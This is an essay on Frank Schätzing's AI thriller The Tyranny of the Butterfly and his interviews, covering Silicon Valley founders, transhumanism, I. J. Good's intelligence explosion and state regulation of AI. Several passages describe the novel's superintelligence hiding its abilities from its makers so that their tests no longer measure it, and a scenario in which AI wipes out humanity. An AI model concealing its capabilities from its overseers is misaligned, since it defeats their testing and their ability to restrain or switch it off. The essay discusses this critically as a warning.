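# Frank Schätzing on Silicon Valley, tech founders and transhumanism

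## Who is Frank Schätzing, and what happens in his novel about AI?

Frank Schätzing, born in Cologne in 1957, is a German novelist who writes long, heavily researched science thrillers. His best-known book is *The Swarm* (2004), in which sea creatures turn on humankind. In 2018 he published *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* (*The Tyranny of the Butterfly*), about a fictional Silicon Valley company, Nordvisk Inc., that loses control of a superintelligence it has built, a machine that outdoes the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The novel and the interviews about it are the main sources for Schätzing's views on tech founders and on transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and the present capacity of the mind.

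Schätzing came to fiction from advertising. According to Deutsche Telekom's short biography, *Frank Schätzing*, he studied communication, wrote copy for the international agencies BMZ and DDB and co-founded the Cologne agency Intevi. His first novel, *Death and the Devil* (1995), is a murder story set in medieval Cologne. He followed it with more Cologne thrillers, including one about a threat to assassinate Bill Clinton at a G8 summit in the city, and then wrote *The Swarm*. That book has sold more than 4.5 million copies and been translated into 27 languages, according to his publisher Kiepenheuer & Witsch's page on his later novel, *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*. The German broadcaster DW reports in its profile *Frank Schätzing creates an AI dystopia in latest thriller* (2018) that he did so much research for *The Swarm* that he turned the material into a second, non-fiction book. DW also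 describes him as following in the footsteps of Michael Crichton, the American author of *Jurassic Park*.

The comparison with Crichton has a political side. Reviewing *The Swarm*, the magazine Strange Horizons observed that thrillers with millions of readers let their authors plant ideas in the public mind. Its example was Crichton's *State of Fear*, a novel that disputes human-made global warming, and it presented Schätzing's eco-thriller as a response. Schätzing has also argued in his own name: in 2021 he published a non-fiction book on the climate crisis, *What If We Just Saved the World?*

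*The Tyranny of the Butterfly* appeared in German on 24 April 2018, at 736 pages, and reached first place on the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. Its publisher, Kiepenheuer & Witsch, lists foreign rights sold to publishers in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Russia and Turkey. The Italian edition is titled *La tirannia della farfalla*. Kiepenheuer & Witsch lists no sale to an English-language publisher, but it offers a summary in English and Jamie Lee Searle's translation of pages 7 to 53.

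### The story

*The Tyranny of the Butterfly* (Schätzing, 2018) opens with an epigraph adapted from the mathematician I. J. Good, on the ultraintelligent machine as man's last invention. The story begins in a country that is South Sudan in all but name, six years after independence and deep in civil war. Major Joshua Agok, a Dinka and an Anglican, leads 120 saboteurs, trained by American strategists, towards an oil town that a warlord called Olony has occupied. Five kilometres of open plain separate them from the town, and Agok counts on the rain and haze to hide his men.

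Halfway across, Agok hears a scream that breaks off. A soldier in front of him vanishes with a wet sound. He hears more screams and, beneath them, a roar that seems to come from thousands of wings, though not birds' wings. He empties his magazine into the rain. Something lands on the baobab beside him, jumps at his face, tears out an eye and burrows into his skull. Others like it eat him alive. When he dies, neither he nor the reader knows what they are.

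The second part opens in Sierra County, a thinly populated former gold-mining district in the Californian mountains. Two holidaymakers in a canoe have found a dead woman hanging in a pine tree over the Yuba River. Luther Opoku, the undersheriff, is a few weeks away from his election as sheriff, though the publisher's summary already calls him sheriff. His department has nine and a half officers for 3,500 inhabitants, and one deputy's radio has been broken for three weeks. With his colleague Ruth Underwood, he works out that the woman drove off the highway at night, left her car against a fir tree and ran in total darkness through the undergrowth and over the edge of a ravine. A man followed her and stood at the edge. Luther guesses he wanted to make sure she was dead.

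The medical examiner, Marianne Hatherley, finds that the woman died of a broken neck between midnight and one o'clock. Somebody had struck her perhaps an hour earlier, and she had partly blocked the blow with her arm. Under her fingernails are traces of skin and stubble, probably from a man's neck. Ruth has checked the number plate and found that the car belongs to Nordvisk Incorporated of Palo Alto. Luther remembers the firm only from a television programme on early forms of artificial intelligence, which he caught just before falling asleep.

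The dead woman was a biologist. According to the audiobook service BookBeat's description of the novel, *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings*, the trail leads Luther to a research facility that Nordvisk runs high in the mountains, and he discovers that the company has been using his quiet county as a testing ground. The detective story then becomes stranger, as dead people are alive again, time no longer runs normally, and Luther doubts his sanity.

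In *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, a review on his own website, the science writer Lars Jaeger explains that Luther has walked through a "gate" into a parallel universe without noticing it. Events there have taken a somewhat different course, and other versions of the same people lead comparable lives. Luther later has to cross into yet another world to deal with arms dealers who travel between universes and have bred dragonflies that are part insect, part machine, and steered by AI. Jaeger adds that villains use the products of this research in the South Sudanese war, which presumably explains what killed Agok and his men.

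The programmer Elmar Nordvisk, founder of the company Nordvisk, is one of a set of Silicon Valley visionaries racing to build the first ultra-intelligent computer. Their expectation that it will solve humanity's great problems is a form of techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will do this if left to its inventors. Nordvisk's company leads the world in speech and face recognition, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and it completes a quantum computer before Google, Microsoft or IBM. Its AI begins to produce results that nobody can follow. The AI grows into a superintelligence, takes control of technical progress and makes the gates possible. For strategic reasons, it also hides its properties and strength from its makers.

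This last turn matters most for the book as a warning about AI. Makers who can see what a machine is able to do may still restrain it or switch it off, but if it hides its abilities, they will go on trusting tests that no longer measure them. Two weeks after publication, the Belgian broadcaster BRF recommended the book and described a supercomputer that eventually comes to see humanity as a disruptive factor. Jaeger reports that in one of the novel's scenarios, AI combined with quantum technology and genetic engineering wipes out humanity. Neither Jaeger nor BRF reveals how Luther's journey ends or names the machine.

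### The trouble with the gates

Jaeger likes the AI in the book but objects to the parallel universes on grounds of physics. Quantum theory describes an atomic nucleus that may or may not have decayed as being in both states at once until it is measured. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated how odd this is by imagining a cat in a closed box whose life depends on such a nucleus. By the same rules, the cat should be both dead and alive until somebody opens the box. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both outcomes occur. In his radical and still controversial account, the world divides into one with a dead cat and one with a living cat, which then develop independently.

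Schätzing borrows Everett's many worlds but lets people and things cross between them. Jaeger points out that Everett's theory rules out any causal connection between the worlds. This is why nobody who opens the box with Schrödinger's cat ever meets the other cat. In Everett's theory, Luther could have any number of counterparts, but he could never visit one, and no arms dealer could carry a dragonfly from one world to another. Jaeger also complains that Schätzing leaves the reader alone with the idea and never properly explains why such worlds might exist.

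The objection looks sound as physics. A defender of the novel could reply that a superintelligence might discover laws that Everett did not know, but that reply would excuse any plot. The objection undermines the gates and the trade in weapons between universes that depends on them, but not the novel's warning. Within a single universe, a company can build a machine that it does not understand, the machine can conceal its abilities, and criminals can get hold of the research. Jaeger praises the novel for its many examples of AI that already existed in 2018 and calls its links between AI, biotechnology and genetic engineering realistic. Even the insect weapons have some basis in fact, since engineers were experimenting with miniature robots and insects at the time, as DW noted. The real harm is to the reader's trust, because the book mixes working technology with impossible technology, and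 a layman who learns that the gates are nonsense may well dismiss the rest too.

Holger Nielen's *Philosophische Grundprobleme in der Science Fiction I*, a German study of philosophical problems in science fiction, classes the novel under parallel worlds as philosophy of history, alongside H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* and Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Nielen complains that people have mostly judged science fiction by whether its technologies could work. He prefers to treat it as a "what if" thought experiment and warns against mistaking it for prediction. In Capra's film, an angel shows a man his town as it would have been without him, and viewers accept this without asking whether angels are physically possible. Read this way, the gates let Schätzing try the same invention in several worlds and compare the results.

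The gates to other worlds also soften the novel's warning, which Jaeger does not mention. A hero who can step into another world still has somewhere to go after a catastrophe. Physics rules out such gates, and without them the danger in the novel becomes more serious. Schätzing takes a harsher view of real AI. He told the magazine *Stern*, as DW reports the interview, that AI could change life enormously for the better but could also end in disaster, and then there would be no going back.

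### Reception, and who is speaking

The book sold well from the start and was still at the top of the *Spiegel* list when BRF recommended it. BRF acknowledged that others, including Arthur C. Clarke and the German thriller writer Karl Olsberg, had already written about the theme, but credited Schätzing with packing every facet of AI research into one thriller. The recommendation has little value as criticism, since it retells the publisher's blurb and includes a prize draw for two copies.

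Jaeger's review is more useful because he disliked much of what he read. He finds the plot far-fetched and the prose overwritten, and he has little patience with the villains, who abuse the genius's trust purely for money. He compares the book with Dan Brown's *Origin*, which also has a brilliant computer scientist with a quantum computer, and with Dave Eggers's *The Circle*. He still recommends it because it shakes people up over a question he thinks society discusses too little. He is hardly a neutral judge on that point, since he had written a book on the power of science, had another on quantum technology due that September, and mentions both in the review.

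The evidence for Schätzing's own views comes from the novel, a handful of interviews and reviewers' interpretations, which are not equally reliable. He narrates the novel closely from his characters' points of view, often without quotation marks, so a character's opinion can look like the narrator's. In the African prologue, the line "This continent breeds rebellion as inevitably as the sunlight produces shade" belongs to Agok, a bitter officer in the middle of a civil war, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Schätzing. The same caution applies to everything the founder Elmar Nordvisk says about technology. DW's interpretation, which is plausible, is that Schätzing uses Nordvisk to reflect on ideas about a technology he himself is sceptical of.

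BRF's review treated one strand of the novel as a forecast when it said that Schätzing "predicts the end of humanity". He said something quite different six months after publication, in Deutsche Telekom's interview *AI creates space for empathy* (2018). His greatest fear was an AI that becomes smarter than people and does not act in their interest, which is more or less the plot of his book. But he assumed, for the time being, that programmers would succeed in building an AI that keeps serving human interests even as it improves itself. He expected it to bring better diagnoses and therapies, and to relieve people of work they should no longer have to do. His greatest hope was that it would leave them more time for their humanity.

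A telecommunications company interviewed Schätzing for its own website, which may have encouraged him to be reassuring, but he said he was convinced that a machine would one day become aware of itself. Jaeger finds the same answer in the novel. Schätzing added that if such a machine's aims clashed with human ones, the machine would surely have the advantage.

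## How does he portray tech founders and the power of their companies?

In his interview with Deutsche Telekom, Schätzing worried about what a machine might one day want, but he did not name any founders or companies. In the novel, Elmar Nordvisk is the machine's maker, and his firm operates in a county whose police can barely keep their cars running.

### Elmar Nordvisk

Jaeger describes Elmar as a genius and the pioneer of a new world; the villains are instead the people who abuse his trust. Like his rivals in the summary by Kiepenheuer & Witsch, he hopes that an ultra-intelligent computer will solve humanity's major problems. That hope is hard to object to, but as a plan it leaves out who decides which problems count as major and what people may have to put up with while the computer works on them. If one company owns the computer, that company will end up deciding, whether or not its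 founder meant it to.

It is harder to tell how much Elmar thinks he is entitled to decide for others. Neither Jaeger nor DW reports him claiming such a right, so the best evidence is what his company does. It uses Sierra County as a testing ground, apparently without asking the 3,500 inhabitants, and the man about to become sheriff there finds out only because a biologist has died. A founder who expects to rescue humanity could easily come to see their consent as unimportant. That is an inference from the plot, and a more charitable reading is that Elmar's subordinates chose the site and told him little.

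The kinder reading does little to excuse Elmar, because his ignorance is the most serious charge against him. He can build a quantum computer before Google does, yet he fails to see that the machine hides its strength from its makers and that people he trusts are exploiting him for money. Jaeger finds this tale of the genius and the bad guys lacklustre, but it deserves a little more credit. A good journalist might expose a founder who lied about his intentions. Elmar is a harder target because he could tell a parliamentary committee everything he believes about his machine and still mislead it.

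An earlier Schätzing thriller, *Limit* (2009), also features a powerful entrepreneur, Julian Orley. The critic Wolfgang Tischer (2009) wrote in *Mann auf dem Mond* that the book reached the top of the bestseller list almost like a law of nature. Orley is absent from the opening scene, which invites a comparison of the machines more than the founders. On a space station 35,786 kilometres above the Earth, a robot called Huros-ED-4 inspects a jammed loading arm. The control centre orders it to clean the joint, but it doesn't, because the splinters its cameras register there match nothing in its memory. Two astronauts go out to help, and the arm suddenly starts moving again and knocks one of them into space.

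The robot is not self-aware, and everyone in the control room can see what it can't do. Equipment like Orley's either follows its owner's orders or visibly fails. Nine years later, Schätzing gave Elmar a computer whose abilities nobody can judge. Elmar legally owns it, but we can infer little from that about who is in charge.

### From good intentions to a war

Secrecy and profit link Elmar's wish to help humanity to the dead soldiers in South Sudan, though the evidence for the role of secrecy is much better than the evidence for the role of profit.

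BookBeat describes the research facility as standing alone in the high mountains and the company that runs it as powerful. In Schätzing's opening chapters, the local police know almost nothing about this company. When Ruth asks what it does, Luther can say only that it is in IT and of considerable stature, and she has to spell out its name for the clerk over the radio. In the dead researcher's car, the contents of the glove compartment lie scattered across the floor mat and the boot is empty. Tyre tracks point to a second vehicle with a similar tread. Ruth's first theory is a violent argument between two people in one car, but the car seems to have been searched, which looks more like an attempt to protect a secret.

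In these chapters, Nordvisk can keep its secrets without bribing or threatening anyone, because the county police are too busy to notice it. No deputy was free to close off the forest track, so an ambulance drives over whatever evidence lay there. One deputy is questioning a man about a missing cat, and another has gone to check whether a woman left her water on. Schätzing treats this as comedy, but it is also his most convincing picture of corporate power.

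The only evidence for a profit motive is Jaeger's claim that the villains want money. The claim at least fits with the secrecy, since outsiders who do not know an invention exists will not notice when somebody sells it.

The African prologue shows why the villains would find customers in the civil war. Major Agok remembers the independence celebrations, when oil magnates, arms dealers, diplomats and preachers crowded into the capital's one impressive hotel. He thinks the whole South is swimming on oil. Since independence, the vice president has attempted a coup, half the army has gone over to him, and the warlord Olony, until recently a government general, has changed sides. Agok reflects that nothing ever improves, "except perhaps for those who supply us with weapons" and those who back a change of power in return for drilling licences.

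These are an embittered soldier's thoughts, and he blames his own people at least as much as foreigners. But the plot seems to support his view. American strategists have trained his men and given them satellite photographs, and the creatures that kill them appear to come from the kind of research Nordvisk does in California. This could have happened without anyone at the company wanting it, as long as each person along the way looked after his own part of the business and didn't ask where the goods went next.

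### What Schätzing says himself

Schätzing's sharpest remark about a real founder is known only second-hand. In a 2018 review, Jaeger quotes him as saying that he does not believe a word Mark Zuckerberg says, but gives neither a date nor an occasion for the remark. In March of that year, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Zuckerberg testified before the US Congress in April, two weeks before the novel came out. If Schätzing made the remark around that time, plenty of people agreed with him, and he may have been thinking of privacy more than of AI.

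Schätzing accuses Zuckerberg of insincerity, whereas Elmar, in the novel, is sincere but wrong. The two criticisms are compatible, but the remark about Zuckerberg does not show that Schätzing had him in mind when he invented Elmar.

Speaking to Deutsche Telekom, Schätzing instead blamed the pace of technology, which he said advances ever faster while society cannot keep up. He called our inventions "homunculi", after the artificial little men of alchemy, and said that they are basically superior to us. Here, at least, his statement closely matches a reviewer's interpretation of the novel. Jaeger writes that people in it no longer feel that they shape society and can only react to changes, as Luther does when he stumbles into another world.

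Schätzing's use of "we" in the interview is odd for the author of this book. He says "we" create the technologies, "we" fall behind them, and "we" will probably manage to program an AI that works in our interest. But a small number of people in a few companies create and program these technologies, while nearly everyone else falls behind. In the novel he draws that line very clearly, between Palo Alto and Sierra County. He also hoped that AI would free people to think about how to "make inequality history". Whether it does will depend a good deal on who collects the money from the work it takes over, which he did not discuss.

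In 2019 he discussed AI with Miriam Meckel, publisher of the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, at the literary festival lit.COLOGNE. The event description on the book site LoveReading gives the topics as jobs, society and whether AI will complement people or replace them. It does not mention who owns the technology. News searches for 2023 to 2026 found no comment by Schätzing on tech founders, so any claim that he opposes today's founders is extrapolated from what he said or wrote in 2018.

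### Greedy men or a race?

An obvious criticism of the plot is that it wrongly attributes the harm to a few men who want money, which implies that employing better men would prevent it. Agok understands why that would not be enough. He tells himself that defeating Olony will not end the civil war, because Olony is only one butcher among many. Another commander would find the same oil, feuds and arms dealers.

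The same reasoning applies in California. Without the traitors around Elmar, the insect weapons might never reach Africa, but his machine would still hide its abilities and his rivals would still be trying to build their own.

The race between those rivals explains more than greed does. A company that fears being overtaken has a reason to keep its research secret, to test it where few people are looking, and to carry on when its AI starts producing results that nobody can follow, since a rival might win while it spends a year trying to understand them. An honest founder would feel this pressure as much as a crook. The book therefore contains the material for a critique of the race, but Jaeger's account suggests that Schätzing built the plot around the crooks and left the race in the background, which makes for an easier thriller but weakens the argument.

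Still, the race does not fully excuse Elmar. His company is ahead of its rivals, and a leading company can use some of its lead to be careful. If he were five years ahead, Elmar could have stopped to investigate the strange results and still finished first, but with a lead of three months he probably could not. How much blame a founder deserves depends partly on how close the competition is.

In the real world, several companies compete to build the most advanced AI, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

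This looks quite unlike the novel, in which one firm has the machine that matters, but power is still concentrated. Downloading a model gives nobody a say in what the next one will be like. Only organisations with enormous data centres can train a frontier model, so the important decisions about a technology that affects everyone still lie with a fairly small group of companies or their bosses, most of them in the United States and China.

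Anyone who shares Schätzing's suspicion of Silicon Valley faces an awkward trade-off. More competition keeps any one founder like Elmar from deciding for everybody, but it also shortens each company's lead, which leaves less time to stop and check what it has built.

### Founders who warn

Unlike several real founders, Elmar does not see the danger coming. Jaeger places the novel in a line of warnings from scientists and from entrepreneurs who invest in AI, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He thinks such people are worth hearing because they know the subject best. But they also have a financial stake in it, and a founder who says his product could end the world is telling investors how powerful it is.

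This suspicion is now common in Germany too. Deutschlandfunk Kultur published *KI-Apokalypse* (2026), in which the economist Maximilian Kasy and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger ask how much control is realistic, under a headline calling the debate about the end of the world a distraction from the core problem. Readers who remember only Schätzing's superintelligence could make the same charge against him. His best defence is the parts set in Sierra County and South Sudan, where people are at the mercy of somebody else's technology without any machine having to turn against humanity.

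A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a financial interest, so it is more useful to ask what that person is prepared to give up. Musk warned about AI for years, then founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Anthropic also warns that the technology it builds could end in catastrophe.

Anthropic has long justified building what it warns about by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that position to others. The argument is serious, and the race in Schätzing's novel supports it, since Elmar's withdrawal would only have cleared the way for his competitors. But it works only if the careful company behaves differently once it is in front. With rivals close behind, a company that paused alone would quickly lose its lead and might not delay the technology much. That is a fair reason not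 to pause, but it also weakens the case for having a careful company at the front, because the lead was supposed to give it time to be cautious.

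## What does he make of the promise to perfect or surpass the human being?

Founders run the risks of this race because they expect a great deal from the machine at the end of it. Schätzing takes up that expectation in the epigraph of *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, which he credits to I. J. Good. In Searle's translation it reads, "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man will ever make". Good's original wording was more hopeful and more careful.

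### Good's argument and the missing half of his sentence

Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them.

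Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", which is too strong, because his premises don't determine how long each machine takes to design the next. If the first machine takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times never add up to more than four years. But if the easy improvements run out and each machine takes twice as long as the last, ten generations take more than two thousand years.

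He concluded from the explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition, and Schätzing leaves it out too.

He also has "will" where Good has "need". In Good's sentence, people can stop inventing if the machine is docile, because it will do the work for them, but they don't have to stop. In the epigraph they have no choice. They will never invent anything again, perhaps because they are superfluous or dead, and there is no longer a condition that a careful builder could meet.

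This may be a free adaptation rather than a misquotation. The English version's credit line, "According to Irving John Good", may well translate the German *nach*, which often marks such an adaptation. Good also repeated the claim later in his paper without the proviso, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes that second version in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*. Vinge objected that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences.

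In 1998, Good wrote a biographical note about himself in the third person for a computing award, which Barrat later found. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his 1965 opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Schätzing's version therefore distorts what Good wrote in 1965 but comes close to what he believed at the end of his life. Barrat's book made the note public five years before the novel appeared, though there is no record that Schätzing knew of it.

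### What the plot does to the hopes

Kiepenheuer & Witsch advertises the novel with two questions about what its visionaries expect from their computer: "Cornucopia of wishes? Or Pandora's box?" In Jaeger's account of the plot, Elmar Nordvisk's machine surpasses human beings, as Good predicted such a machine would.

Elmar's machine lacks the docility that Good required. His proviso was odd, since he expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. We could rely on that explanation only if we already knew that the machine was docile, and a machine that hides its strength from its makers, as Elmar's does, could just as easily give them bad advice. The plot is almost a commentary on this proviso, which the epigraph leaves out.

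Transhumanists have two further hopes, a much longer life and a union of human and machine. No character expresses either hope in Searle's translated chapters, and Jaeger and DW mention none who does. The plot does contain grim versions of both. Arms dealers breed dragonflies that are part flesh and part machine. The dead return, according to the publisher's summary, but presumably only as counterparts from a parallel universe. If Luther met a living counterpart of the dead biologist in another world, the woman in the pine tree would still be dead. The transhumanist idea of copying a mind into a computer has the same problem, because the original person would still die. It is impossible to tell whether Schätzing intended the parallel.

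Marianne Hatherley, the medical examiner in the translated chapters, thinks improving human beings is hopeless. She comes from a long line of drunks, failed gold-diggers and lying preachers who, as she sees it, all handed down "the same screwed-up helix". She has concluded that she must be bad too and that nobody can change nature. A transhumanist would offer to repair the helix. Schätzing treats her theory as comedy and undercuts it by making her good at her job and the only one in her family with an academic degree.

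In the African prologue, the Dinka goddess Abuk stole from the High God Nhialic to give humans more than he intended. Deeply offended, he withdrew and now intervenes only as the rain, "to the blessing and ruin of all". A few paragraphs later, Major Agok, a Dinka officer, looks at his mud-covered soldiers and thinks of the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend who in some versions turns on his maker. These images suit a novel about a stolen power and a dangerous servant, but they are Agok's thoughts about his own war.

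### More time to be human

Schätzing's fullest statement in his own name is Deutsche Telekom's *Interview with thriller author Frank Schätzing* (2018), the October conversation in which he hoped for more time for "our humanity". Asked whether a self-aware machine would dominate people or be useful to them, he replied that self-awareness "would not necessarily be a bad thing". He said such a machine might have ideas for everyday life that would never occur to us, and might run the financial system better.

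He is convinced that self-awareness will come, but a moment later he calls it a "remote vision". He cares mainly about whether programmers have made the machine able to communicate with us and given it aims that do not clash with ours. Good had said much the same in a 1959 lecture at IBM. He said the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". Stafforini quotes the passage on his website.

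Schätzing ties the danger more closely to self-awareness than he needs to. He speaks of the intentions a machine "will then have", as if it could have none before becoming self-aware. But a chess program pursues checkmate without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of anything, and a far more capable program could pursue a harmful goal in the same way. His novel is better on this point, because the machine's scheme to hide its strength requires planning but would work equally well whether or not the machine felt anything.

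When the interviewer asked whether people would grow lazy if AI did everything for them, Schätzing said no. He argued that our society is the most technically developed there has ever been and surely also the busiest, so technology evidently does not make people idle. He said people will find new activities, which he hopes will call on their empathy, and will be able to think about how to act in the interest of the ten billion people he expects on Earth in 2050.

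This answers the worry about laziness but weakens his own hope for AI. If two centuries of labour-saving machines have produced the busiest society in history, it is not obvious why the next machine should give people more free time. He does, however, welcome AI only if it relieves people of the work that has held them back.

He does not mention transhumanism in the interview, and searches found no other statement by him on it, so his position has to be inferred. He shares several of its premises. He believes that machines can be conscious and can surpass us, and he wants them to find better treatments for disease. He seems to disagree with transhumanists about what is wrong with people as they are. He complains of a lack of time, empathy and equality, and wants technology to relieve ordinary people of work so that they can attend to one another, but he does not say that he wants them to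 be cleverer or to live to 200.

A transhumanist could fairly reply that a longer life is also more time for our humanity. Nothing Schätzing has said rules that out.

### The business of living longer

Eight months before the novel appeared, Metzinger (2017), in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, described several real ambitions of this kind. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had launched the company Calico in 2013 to help people "lead longer and healthier lives". Aubrey de Grey, who co-founded a research centre on ageing, regarded ageing as an engineering problem and expected medicine eventually to add years to people's lives faster than they used them up. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist employed at Google, had predicted that by 2045 people would multiply their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with machines.

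Metzinger calls all this "mortality denial". He argues that people know they will die and cannot bear it, so there has always been a market for relief. Religion supplied it first, and Silicon Valley now offers a religion without God or churches that also advertises its technology.

This is a persuasive account of the sales pitch but a weak argument against the research, because people can want something for foolish reasons and still get it. Metzinger is right that everyone will die eventually, but that would still be true if people stayed healthy until 120.

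The transhumanist case does not depend on immortality either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in a 2005 fable about a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. The kingdom has grown so used to the dragon that its moralists argue that being eaten gives life meaning. The dragon stands for ageing, which Bostrom thinks we would never accept if it were new. We already treat cancer, heart disease and dementia as evils to fight, and ageing is the main reason people get them. Anyone who wants "better therapies", as Schätzing does, will find it hard to say at what age they should stop.

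Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, a German study of transhumanism, raises a different objection, that progress is not a mathematical quantity and depends on how a society develops. He points out that while followers of Kurzweil, the movement's central figure since his 2005 book, were announcing superintelligence, life expectancy in the United States was falling for the third year running because of the drug crisis. This is a good reason to doubt that a cure for ageing would reach everyone, though it doesn't show that ageing is incurable. The objection is close to Schätzing's concern with inequality.

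Founders have kept investing since then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put 180 million dollars into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016, partly because he hoped brain implants would help people keep pace with AI. In January 2024 the company placed its first human implant in a paralysed man, who learned to move a computer cursor by thought.

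Few people would begrudge him that, but the same device would become a problem if healthy people needed it to keep their jobs. Schätzing has not commented on either company, but his wish for machines to relieve people of work is hard to reconcile with a plan to upgrade people to compete with machines.

### Founders as readers of science fiction

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) examines where some of these founders look for their picture of the future. Many of them admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent superintelligences called Minds run a society without money or compulsory work. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes. Jeff Bezos names Banks as a favourite, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers the series the best picture of life after human-level AI. Dario Amodei,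 the head of Anthropic, has written that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy".

Banks was a socialist who detested the super-rich, so commentators usually say that the billionaires have misread him. Boucher and McAvan think the novels are partly to blame. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, that does evil to cause good, and its citizens leave the serious decisions to the Minds. A founder can use this as an excuse for causing upheaval now in the name of abundance later, and for not asking voters.

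There is better evidence of what founders like to quote than of why they act. The evidence is weaker for Altman. Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists Banks among his declared preferences, but in the main text they write only that commentators associate OpenAI's vision with Banks's fictional society, the Culture. They concede that science fiction does not determine what the industry builds, and treat it as a ready-made justification.

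Founders can borrow much less from Schätzing's novel, since its superintelligence deceives the people who made it. In the Telekom interview, however, he hopes that machines will do the work and people will have time for one another, which is surprisingly close to Banks's utopia. But while the Minds largely run society in the Culture, Schätzing wants people to use their free time to work out for themselves how ten billion of them should live.

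## Who does he think should control AI, and has that control arrived?

People can decide for themselves how to live with AI only if someone can overrule the companies that build it. Schätzing has addressed who that should be only once, and indirectly. According to DW's summary of his 2018 interview with the magazine *Stern*, he pointed out that some prominent AI researchers demand state supervision of their field. DW then reports his warning that there would be no going back after an AI disaster.

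DW paraphrases Schätzing's remark about state supervision and does not attribute the demand to him. He drew attention to the demand and probably sympathised with it, since people usually point out such demands because they see some merit in them, and it would be odd to reject supervision while warning of a disaster nobody could undo. But he may only have been reporting what experts say.

Elon Musk had already raised the idea in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US state governors that they should regulate AI before something went wrong.

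### The case for acting first

Schätzing also complained to Deutsche Telekom that society cannot keep up with its own inventions. "We are incapable of following them socially", he said, adding that we always need a long time to adapt.

Together, the two remarks suggest an argument that he never spelled out. Countries have mostly learned to regulate technology from accidents. The sedative thalidomide, sold in West Germany as Contergan from 1957, harmed thousands of unborn children before the manufacturer withdrew it in 1961. Only in 1976 did the country pass a law that made companies prove a drug safe and effective before selling it. This is a terrible way to learn, but it works as long as withdrawing the product stops the harm and lawmakers pass the necessary laws before something worse arrives.

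Schätzing doubts that AI meets either condition. He told *Stern* that a disaster might be final, and he told Deutsche Telekom that society is too slow. The argument also needs a third premise, that private companies make the important decisions. This premise is drawn from the novel, where Nordvisk answers to nobody in Sierra County, because in the Telekom interview Schätzing speaks only of what "we" invent. The conclusion that somebody outside the company must be able to stop a dangerous machine before anyone switches it on is also a reconstruction.

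The premises support that conclusion, but the premise about slowness also counts against it. Parliaments and ministries belong to the society that lags behind. If people are "incapable" of keeping up, a state supervisor will understand the machine no better than Luther Opoku does. If they only need time, as Schätzing says a moment later, supervision could work, provided that the technology develops slowly enough for the supervisors to catch up.

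Drug licensing shows how to make AI wait. The lawmakers of 1976 could not foresee the medicines of 2026, but they didn't need to, because they put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If officials are slow, the drug stays off the market, whereas without the law patients would already be taking it. Under a similar rule for AI, society's slowness would delay the company instead of endangering everyone else.

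Schätzing hopes AI will lead to better therapies, and some patients would die waiting for them during the delay. Those deaths would be irreversible too, but a country could relax overly cautious rules the following year, whereas it probably couldn't regain control of a superintelligence.

### Which rule, and which state?

Schätzing names no institution, law or threshold. "State supervision" could mean anything from a permit before training to a fine after an accident, and only the permit would address his worry about irreversible disasters. The omission therefore matters, but it doesn't refute the case for controlling AI in advance.

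His novel shows a weakness in regulating AI only once tests reveal dangerous abilities, since its AI hides its abilities from the people testing it. It would be safer to base the threshold for intervening on what goes into a model. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The company can work out that number in advance, and the model can't hide it.

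Such a limit becomes less effective over time, because better methods produce more capable AI with the same number of calculations. It might also not cover Elmar Nordvisk at all, since nobody measures a quantum computer's work in floating-point operations.

Geography also makes AI difficult to control. Jaeger reads the novel as showing that the consequences of technology no longer stay in one place, so research in California decides a battle in Africa. A government can inspect laboratories on its own territory, but it has little control over a foreign company whose products reach its citizens through the internet.

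A more serious objection is that states misuse AI too. In one of the novel's scenarios an AI wipes out humanity, and Jaeger describes it as a military threat. He blames villains and arms dealers for the weapons in South Sudan and names no government, so the plot only partly supports this objection. But American strategists train Major Agok's saboteurs, and the dealers' customers could easily include a defence ministry.

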